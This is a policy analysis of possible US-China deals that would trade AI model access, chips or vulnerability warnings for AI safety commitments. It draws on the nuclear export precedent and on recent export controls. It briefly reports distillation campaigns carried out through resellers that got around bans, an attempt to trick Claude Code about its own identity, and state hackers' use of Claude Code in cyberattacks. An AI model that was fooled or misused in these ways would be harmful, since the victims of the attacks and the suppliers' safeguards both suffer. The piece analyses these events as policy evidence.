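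By then the restrictions did China little harm. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that American suppliers might lose more than China would. One researcher, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025), said that American curbs on chips and chipmaking machines "have real teeth" but the nuclear ones do not. *U.S. Bets Billions of Dollars in Low-Cost Loans Can Revive Nuclear Power* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by Westinghouse, reported that the government was lending $17.5 billion to help American utilities order equipment for AP1000 reactors, and that China was already building a version of the design "at industrial scale".

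In *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"* (2026), Jessica Lovering calls the exchange behind Atoms for Peace an "elementary bargain" for access to superior technology. The United States no longer has much to offer China in such a bargain.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The agreement worked, as far as it did, because the commitments required China to give up little. Washington asked China to forgo some exports, including reactors for a customer that could not pay, and to adopt rules that most other suppliers already had. It did not ask China to reduce its arsenal or slow its nuclear industry. C was therefore low enough for a moderately attractive offer to exceed it.

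Most AI safety commitments would apply to China's own best models, so Beijing would probably give up more by making them than it would with nonproliferation commitments. A closer equivalent would be the promise suggested earlier for a joint aid programme, to withhold the weights of models that fail tests for dangerous abilities. Even that promise is harder than giving up reactor sales to Iran. China could refuse Iran and still sell to Pakistan, but to keep an open-weight model from a few users it would have to withhold the model from everyone, including the countries it wants to help.

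American reactors were only moderately scarce, since China could buy others. But only Washington could permit the sale of American designs, and one of them, the AP1000, proved valuable enough for China to base an industry on it. Slightly old AI models would be a weaker offer than access to those designs, and chips are probably a stronger one, as the researcher's remark about "real teeth" suggests.

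Licences gave Washington leverage as long as China needed further deliveries. The licences helped secure China's 2003 assurance about passing on technology, five years after the agreement came into operation. The leverage faded once Chinese firms could build the reactors themselves. Chips would give Washington similar leverage as long as China needed each new generation.

Washington could also check the nuclear promises without much Chinese help, although not always quickly. American intelligence found the ring magnets, and in 1991 it found the Algerian reactor, several years after China had started work on it. Outsiders can also test any AI model that a Chinese company releases. But they would find it much harder to confirm that the company had tested a model before release, or that it was not keeping a more dangerous one for its own use.

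The last condition was that Congress had written its demands into law. This raised p, because Einhorn and Gallucci could point to the text to resist new demands after China had met the old ones. The 2018 restrictions lowered p for any later offer. Washington cut back the benefit partly because China had become a competitor, and no Chinese promise about Iran or Pakistan could have prevented that. In an AI deal, Beijing might reasonably ask for the conditions to be set in a statute rather than promised by an administration. Congress would then have to pass the statute. Even though Congress had set the conditions for the nuclear agreement itself, the House voted 393 to 29 in November 1997 to lengthen its review of the agreement from 30 days to 120.

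## Would China value access to American AI models?

American AI models are easier for China to replace than American reactors were, since Chinese companies already build their own models. But "access" covers several offers, and some would be harder for China to refuse than others.

### Four kinds of access

| Offer | What China would receive | What its own models do not provide | Could the United States withdraw it? |
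|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid use | Use of models on general sale, through an app or the supplier's servers | A lead of some months, largest on the hardest tasks | Yes, at once |
| Monitored use of restricted models | Use of models not on general sale by vetted organisations, whose activity the supplier records | The strongest skills in finding software flaws | Yes, at once |
| Model weights | A copy of the trained parameters, to run and modify | The same abilities, with no supplier watching | No |
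| Defensive help | Warnings about software flaws, with fixes, but no use of the model that found them | Knowledge of particular flaws that American companies have already found | Only future warnings |

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests further ways to limit the first two. A supplier could offer a narrow model for healthcare or supply chains, filter the answers, slow the model down or cap the number of copies running at once. Each limit makes access safer to give but also brings V closer to A. The post also proposes giving rivals narrow models that mainly help defence, in return for promises to stop certain risky development and not to steal American model weights.

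### Bans on one side, registration on the other

Anthropic does not allow people in China to use its products. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the company also blocked Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, citing national security. OpenAI began blocking software connections to its models from China in July 2024. Many Chinese users get around the bans. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that Chinese programmers like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, even though some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI".

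China's own rules also restrict access to American models. Since August 2023, anyone offering generative AI to the public in China has had to follow the state's content rules. A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The Administration can have other agencies block foreign services that do not comply with the rules. Organisations that use AI only for their own work are exempt.

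Lifting the American bans would do little to bring American chatbots to the Chinese public unless Beijing also approved them, presumably after the supplier agreed to censor their answers. It would matter more for work inside companies, such as writing software, where the American bans are the main obstacle. Chinese limits on sending data abroad would still exclude the most sensitive users.

Many Chinese companies would probably buy this ordinary access, but Beijing wouldn't necessarily make a safety commitment to obtain it. Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant where the market would spread the benefits anyway, and here the market includes cheaper Chinese models. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that after the June cut-off, Chinese developers could advertise reliability as well as low prices.

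Some Chinese developers object to the suppliers themselves. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. For ordinary paid use, then, V − A is small, p is low and D is high, so Beijing would probably lose more than it gained by making even an undemanding commitment.

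### Distillation as evidence of demand

Chinese companies have nevertheless gone to great trouble to obtain answers from American models. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used "transfer stations", resellers that get around American companies' regional bans.

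China's commerce ministry called the US accusations about distillation groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

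Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes talks in Chengdu in July at which American officials complained about distillation. Chinese officials defended it as standard practice. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

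The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. The advisory calls it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, and an American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

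The amount of data involved suggests that distillation can't explain all of a model's ability. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion tokens of American answers would be less than a tenth of one percent of its training data. But a small amount of good material can have a large effect late in training, when developers teach a model to reason or write code. In one project that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation could plausibly explain the fast spread of particular skills, but much less of the rest of a model's ability. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

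Some details in the advisory are also wrong or odd. It says DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, which came out in August and September 2025. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These problems make the advisory a less reliable record of who took what, but they cast little doubt on whether the practice occurs, because Reuters found it described in Chinese papers, patents and company documents.

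### Why copying answers differs from wanting access

A developer that collects a model's answers as training data wants to keep them and stop needing the model's supplier. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to pay for a difficult answer once and train on it many times. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in the second week of June, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected the data and trained on it within about five weeks, and nobody could use Fable for part of that time.

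Supervised access would forbid this use. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict training rival models on their outputs, and monitoring would help them enforce the restriction. The advisory also recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A Chinese laboratory with official access would be an obvious suspect, and it couldn't be sure that the answers it received were genuine. V would fall even if the supplier never cut off the laboratory's access.

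Some of the demand is for uses other than training data. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. A company like this might welcome a legal subscription, but it could already get the service through resellers. A legal offer would therefore have to compete with the grey market as well as with Chinese models.

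Washington would have more to offer if American companies stopped selling their best models. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs that ChinaTalk translates, raised the concern in April that they might. Developers that are behind would then be unable to distil those models and would struggle even to find out how they worked. But no offer of supervised access would restore what these developers would miss most, which is outputs to train their own models on.

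Giving China the model weights would restore it. As with any downloaded model, p would be close to 1 and D close to zero, and China could remove the safeguards and distil the model freely. But this would be power sharing, and the US government objects even to Chinese companies copying a model's answers, so it would be very unlikely to hand over the model itself.

Model weights also lose value quickly. If Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, they would have something similar within a year. A five-year commitment to share new weights every six months would require about ten deliveries, and the United States could refuse any of them after the first. An offer that looks irrevocable would therefore depend on American promises, much as a subscription does.

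### Who was left out of Project Glasswing?

Access to restricted models looked most valuable to China in April 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it publicly because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The model had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used piece of video software. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations a version of the model for defensive work through Project Glasswing, along with $100 million in usage credits.

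The first partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, but no Chinese company. Anthropic also left out OpenAI, its American rival, so nationality was not the only reason for exclusion (Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*). When Anthropic later enlarged the project, it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*). The Chinese payment services Alipay and WeChat Pay would easily meet that threshold.

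China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, whom ChinaTalk also translates, saw two dangers. Chinese security companies would improve more slowly than Glasswing's members, and Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies would stay exposed for longer because they use much of the same open-source software. Anyone can download a published fix for open-source software, so the analysts overstated the second danger when they wrote that Chinese companies could not get the fixes. Chinese companies are still at a disadvantage because Glasswing's members learn of the flaws earlier and nobody in the project checks software used only in China.

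Not every Chinese expert resented the project. A pseudonymous security researcher told the Chinese outlet X.PIN that it made sense to let large companies check their systems first. The researcher expected the model to let people with little skill carry out attacks, but said the published flaws would not yet let anyone empty users' Alipay accounts.

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials feared the model could become an offensive cyber weapon. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* adds that they questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. Their question is the most direct sign that Beijing might want an American model, though the account comes from unnamed people. The question also resembles Beijing's complaint about chip controls.

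In public, Beijing asked for other things. At the end of August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster that often signals official thinking, said the United States must prove that its own AI companies follow the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any substantive talks on AI. It also called for the two sides to agree on the line between real security threats and mere technological competition.

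Meanwhile, Chinese companies built substitutes. Yang, Liu and Osawa report that the release of Mythos Preview persuaded DeepSeek's founder to take outside money for the first time, and DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wrote in May that he expected Chinese models to have comparable hacking skills soon. In the test that the House chairmen cited, Zhipu had roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits by September. This suggests that monitored use of Mythos Preview would have given China a scarce ability for about five months. Newer restricted models could restore the advantage, but probably not for long.

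The burden would be high for both sides. An American supplier monitoring Chinese security teams would see which systems they examined and what weaknesses they found. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial U.S.-China talks, reports that some Chinese experts fear even joint safety tests could be used to collect intelligence.

Washington would worry about helping hackers. According to Just Security, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code in 2025 to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic discovered and exposed the campaign, so monitoring can catch misuse, but it came too late to prevent the successful attacks.

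The June order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's top models shows how little risk Washington would tolerate. A person familiar with the matter said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead attributed the order to a warning that users could remove Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’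 US organizations* (2026). China is unlikely to be included in such a list, and if it were, it would have little reason to trust that its access would last.

### Sharing warnings without sharing the model

Defensive help avoids some of these problems because China would receive the results without using the model. The value of this help also depends less on the gap between the two countries' models. Even with an equally good model, China would have to repeat searches for vulnerabilities that American companies had already done, and attackers could meanwhile exploit any it had not yet found.

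Washington could trade early warning of software flaws, but not published fixes, which are available to everyone. Suppose that attackers need two days after a fix is published to work out how to exploit the flaw, and that Chinese power companies need 30 days to install the fix everywhere. The companies are then exposed for 28 days. Receiving the fix 14 days before publication would cut their exposure to 14 days. But during the two weeks before publication, anyone in China who had seen the warning would know of a flaw that most of the world had not yet repaired.

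Chinese law makes this risk hard to contain. Since September 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them, and the ministry shares the reports with other state bodies. American officials would assume that the warnings also reached China's military and intelligence hackers. The same regulations forbid telling foreigners other than the product's maker about unpublished flaws, so Chinese researchers could not freely share their own findings in return.

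Microsoft's experience suggests the problem is real. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products, and Chinese companies have long been members. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking information. In August 2025, after attacks on its SharePoint software that it attributed partly to Chinese state hackers, Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members now receive a written description when the fix comes out.

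A workable offer would probably have to be similarly modest:

- It would cover software that both countries use heavily, such as open-source operating systems, so that American engineers would not need to see Chinese banks' code.
- Chinese recipients would get fixes and instructions for detecting attacks, without working exploits or the methods that produced them.
- For the most dangerous flaws, they would get the fix only a day or two before publication, or at the same moment as everyone else but with help in installing it.
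- Beijing would exempt the shared warnings from its reporting rule and let Chinese researchers send warnings back.

Singer wants the American and Chinese governments to compare how they test models for extreme risks, but not to explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive information. He wants American developers to help decide what is safe to disclose, and he rejects trading chips for safety.

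These limits would reduce V as well as the danger. If the limited warnings were worth 15 points more to China than what it could find alone, on the scale used earlier, and p were 0.8, the expected gain would be 12. D would be small if China kept its own security teams, and a warning is useful even if no others follow, so the offer could persuade China to make a light commitment, such as reporting serious AI accidents to Washington. It would not persuade China to withhold the weights of a leading open model, because Chinese companies would lose users around the world.

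Even the light commitment might be easier to obtain as a mutual duty than in exchange for warnings. The United States also benefits when Chinese companies fix software that both countries use, because attackers can use compromised computers in China to reach American targets. A US threat to withhold warnings would therefore be less credible than a threat to withhold chips.

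## How much does China want American chips and chipmaking equipment?

The United States can pressure China by threatening to withhold chips because Chinese companies cannot get enough good ones at home. Yet in 2026 Beijing blocked mainland imports of most of the Nvidia chips that Washington had approved for sale. That November, it protested when Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting similar chips abroad. Any estimate of how much Beijing values relief from export controls has to account for both actions.

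### Four goods and their controls

Relief from export controls could cover finished AI chips, the memory that goes into them, the machines that make them, or remote access to chips in other countries.

For finished chips, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets its limits mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more generally needs a licence for China, and Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The rules also cover most advanced chips made in foreign factories, because those factories use American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes an uneven but clear expansion of the controls since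 October 2022.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Without enough HBM, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the world's supply, and the United States has restricted sales to China since December 2024. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis, notes that the United States was slow to restrict these sales, which gave China time to stockpile HBM.

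Chipmaking equipment comes mostly from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Controls on older machines are looser. According to Rhodium Group, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron were still servicing equipment that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, relied on to produce advanced chips.

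Remote access was the least controlled of the four until November 2026, because the rules covered shipping chips but not renting them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler called this "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. His bill to extend the controls to remote access has passed the House.

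### The H20, which Beijing could do without

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to stay under the American limits. It has about 15% of the H200's processing performance but plenty of memory, so it is poor for training large models but good for inference (running trained models).

On 9 April 2025, the day Washington raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 chip to China now required a licence. In July, Nvidia announced that the White House had promised to grant the licences. American officials gave conflicting accounts of why. Some said the restriction had been meant as leverage in negotiations from the start, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that lifting it was a concession in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such exchange. Lutnick also said he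 wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which gave Beijing a good reason to set D, the cost of dependence, very high.

Beijing already had rules it could use to refuse Nvidia's H20 chips. According to Rhodium Group, energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred companies from installing them, but officials had not enforced those rules. Regulators began to discourage purchases in the summer of 2025. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that by late September the Cyberspace Administration had "once again" told companies not to buy Nvidia chips, and that Beijing had also accused Nvidia of breaking China's anti-monopoly law.

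China's response to the H20 is weak evidence of how it would respond to a better offer. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had roughly five times the H20's raw processing performance, so the H20's advantages were its memory, its software and how many Nvidia could supply. Beijing could turn it down without giving up anything needed to train frontier models.

### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

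The H200 was a much better offer. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, but that no Chinese chip has matched its capabilities, especially for training. Washington seemed keen to sell it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

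The United States cleared about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times story, puts the limit at 100,000. Even at the lower limit, ten buyers could have imported 750,000 chips in total.

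Very few H200 chips reached China. In July, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Washington was by then extending licences to more buyers, but this had made almost no difference to deliveries (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). In September, Stan reported that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips.

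Beijing relaxed its position slightly during the summer. It planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, buy limited numbers of American chips if they could explain why Chinese chips would not do. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training chips while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and officials wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August. By early November, several large internet companies had that many, and smaller quantities had come in through intermediaries.

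Most of the others were in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border separate from the mainland's. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there. Chinese regulators had told companies that they could ship chips to Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the city doesn't have enough electricity to run them. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not including the rest of the servers or the cooling.

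This episode is unusually informative because Beijing did not have to promise anything in return, so C in the earlier test was close to zero. The buyers did have to meet the terms of American licences. With C that low, a country should refuse only if D is larger than p × (V − A). Beijing evidently judged that D was larger for several hundred thousand chips, but not for the first few tens of thousands.

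That pattern makes sense if each extra chip is worth less than the one before. The first chips go to training frontier models, where Chinese substitutes are weakest, so V − A is largest. Later ones would mostly go to inference, which Huawei's chips can handle, and would make Chinese companies more dependent on Nvidia. An American negotiator who valued the H200 licences at the full 750,000 chips would therefore greatly overestimate what Beijing would give for them.

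### The chips Beijing defended

Chinese companies that could not install Nvidia's best chips at home had already turned to data centres in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells Chinese customers computing power from Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. American investigators suspect it of also diverting chips to China illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

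On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia to meet Xi, Washington issued a rule to close the route. Commerce published it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Its text, which Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes, gives the aim as weakening the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The main provisions are:

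- **Threshold.** A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to covered customers. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- **Customers.** The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. That includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The data centre itself can be anywhere in the world.
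- **Five countries at risk of diversion.** Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the final customer is, with an exception for buyers whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States.
- **Dates.** The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

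Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s, enough for a research group or a modest commercial service. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received would be about thirteen times that amount. The rule exempts computing that companies use only to recommend products or posts, which Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes as an exception for online retailers and social media. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips abroad to recommend TikTok videos, but not to train a large language model. Morrison Foerster also notes that the data-centre control leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which other rules cover.

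Beijing objected the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said they went against understandings between the two governments (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

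Such protests are poor evidence of how much Beijing values what it is defending, because they are frequent and easy to make. At the end of May, the Bureau had published guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences for advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry strongly condemned it, although lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that it mainly restated existing rules. Better evidence is that the companies paid to move work to Malaysia and Singapore, and Beijing let them.

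### Why refuse chips at home and defend them abroad?

Beijing's desire to protect Huawei explains much of the difference. A Chinese company that trains a model in Malaysia does not put Nvidia chips in a mainland data centre, where they could displace Huawei's. The Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted to keep the H200s in Hong Kong for the same reason, to help domestic chipmakers grow.

If Huawei already sells every good chip it can make, imports would relieve a shortage without taking any of its sales. Protection would still help Huawei by getting people to write the software its chips need. Rhodium Group judged in 2025 that CUDA, the platform on which developers program Nvidia chips, was far easier to deploy and maintain than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips will find the faults in CANN and write the missing tools. If they could all have H200s,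 few would bother, and Huawei would find it harder to sell its chips once it could make enough of them.

Fear of a later cut-off only partly explains Beijing's policy on American chips. A chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working whatever Washington decides, while rented capacity abroad can be withdrawn in 90 days. If Beijing feared only cut-offs, it would have imported as many H200s as possible and discouraged companies from renting abroad, but it did almost the opposite.

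The fear makes more sense over several generations of chips, since a company that builds its systems around Nvidia's chips will also want Nvidia's later ones. Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to buy H20s but, for this reason, to keep investing in Huawei's alternatives. Beijing also worries about the security of American chips, mainly those used inside China. In July 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, and some members of Congress want American AI chips to carry technology that verifies their location. A foreign government that could locate or disable chips could do more harm in a Chinese power company's data centre than in a rented one in Malaysia.

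Several contributors to ChinaFile's discussion thought Beijing was bargaining. One suggested that it was pressuring Nvidia to gain leverage over Jensen Huang, who seemed to have great influence with Trump. Another was sure that Beijing was pressing Washington to loosen its technology controls further. Refusing the H20 was consistent with this, because a buyer who looks eager is unlikely to get a better offer. The offer later improved from the H20 to the H200.

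The American policy gave Beijing a further reason to hold out. American officials justified the H20 sales by arguing that the United States should permit whatever chips Huawei could nearly match, so that Nvidia would keep the Chinese market. Rhodium Group points out that under such a policy, each Chinese advance leads Washington to permit better American chips. Supporting Huawei therefore gives Beijing access to better American chips as well as Huawei's own.

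Beijing did not buy the H200 freely when it became available, which suggests it had not just been holding out for a better chip. Officials let in 10,000 chips at a time and asked companies to justify each purchase, which looks more like rationing than bargaining. Bargaining seems most plausible as an explanation for the November protest, since Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen three days after Washington issued the rule.

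Chinese companies wanted more American chips than their government would allow. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Hundreds of thousands of H200s stood unused across the border. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow into China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weaker but comply with the export rules, for over $35 billion.

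This gap is natural, because each company benefits from its own purchases while the harm to China's chip industry is spread across everyone. ByteDance loses little if Huawei's software improves a year later. Letting companies rent abroad gives them some of what they want with little harm to Huawei, and defending that arrangement in public doesn't hurt Beijing at home. Of the four explanations, protecting Huawei fits both the blocked imports and the November protest, while the companies' demand helps to explain the exceptions. The fear of dependence explains why Beijing cares so much about having a domestic supplier.

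The companies could still change Beijing's mind if the shortage got bad enough. The July concessions came after months of refusal, and Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, told Feng that domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

### How large is the shortage?

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. This compares only two sites, and China could make up some of the difference by using many smaller ones. But the size of the largest site matters a great deal for training a single large model, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and long distances slow that exchange.

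China has plenty of electricity, and Epoch did not attribute the gap to a shortage of it. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's to do the same work.

Estimates of Huawei's chip output vary widely. For 2025, Rhodium Group cites an internal US government figure of 200,000 Ascend chips and outside projections of 700,000 or more. The higher projections include parts that Huawei obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through two Chinese design firms, so they overstate what China could make by itself. According to Rhodium, Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips by July of that year.

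An Ascend 910C also has only about a third of a Blackwell's raw processing performance, so even 700,000 of them would match only about 230,000 Blackwells. That is 6% of Nvidia's figure, even though the comparison uses a full year of Huawei's production and little more than half a year of Nvidia's. At 200,000 chips, the share would be below 2%.

An H200 has about 1.3 times the processing performance of a Huawei 910C, so the 600,000 H200s that Beijing is leaving unused in Hong Kong match roughly 780,000 of Huawei's chips. That is more than the 700,000 that some outsiders projected Huawei would make in 2025. Huawei has since increased production and introduced a better chip, the Ascend 950, so the stockpile would equal a smaller share of its output today.

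Chinese chips are already good enough for some commercial work. In December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run models on Huawei chips and said that the Ascend 950 handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. This is consistent with Beijing's instruction to use Chinese processors for running models and save scarce Nvidia H200s for training. It doesn't show that DeepSeek could train its next frontier model entirely on Huawei chips. But a company that runs its models on Ascend chips can use more of its Nvidia chips for training, so even inferior domestic chips reduce the value of an American offer.

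Chinese models trail American ones by only months despite the large gap in hardware. Renting computing power abroad, smuggling chips, distillation and skilful engineering all help. Rhodium Group adds that DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which alarmed Washington in early 2025, on Nvidia chips from before the controls tightened. The shortage probably does the most damage after training, by making it harder for a company to serve hundreds of millions of users or let its researchers run more experiments, and benchmark scores don't measure those effects.

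### Is equipment worth more to Beijing than chips?

Beijing objects to the H200 mainly because it competes with Chinese chips, so Beijing should be more interested in goods that help China make its own.

| Good | When it adds computing power | Effect on Chinese suppliers | What a cut-off would take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | Within weeks of delivery | Compete with Huawei | Later generations, but not chips already installed |
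| High-bandwidth memory | Within months, inside Chinese chips | Helps Huawei, but competes with Chinese memory makers | New supplies, after any stockpile runs out |
| Chipmaking equipment | After a year or more of installation and tuning | Helps Chinese chipmakers, but competes with Chinese toolmakers | Spare parts, servicing and newer machines |
| Remote access | At once | Little direct competition at home | All of it |

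According to the industry association SEMI, China spent $49.6 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, or 42% of the world total, and foreign companies supplied most of it. Much of the spending went on factories for ordinary chips, and some companies bought early because they expected tighter controls. Even so, Beijing welcomed foreign equipment and did not hold it at the border, while it was preparing to discourage foreign AI chips.

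China also protects its toolmakers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to show that at least half of their equipment would be Chinese, an unpublished rule that favours companies such as Naura and AMEC. But officials relaxed the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines were not good enough. Beijing later made the same distinction for chips when it admitted some H200s for training but kept inference for Huawei. The equipment rule was less restrictive, since even its strict version let chipmakers buy up to half of their equipment abroad.

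Another Reuters investigation that month described a secret laboratory in Shenzhen that had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A government funding such an effort must value the result highly. It may also value foreign machines less as its own nears completion, so the offer would be worth most if Washington made it soon.

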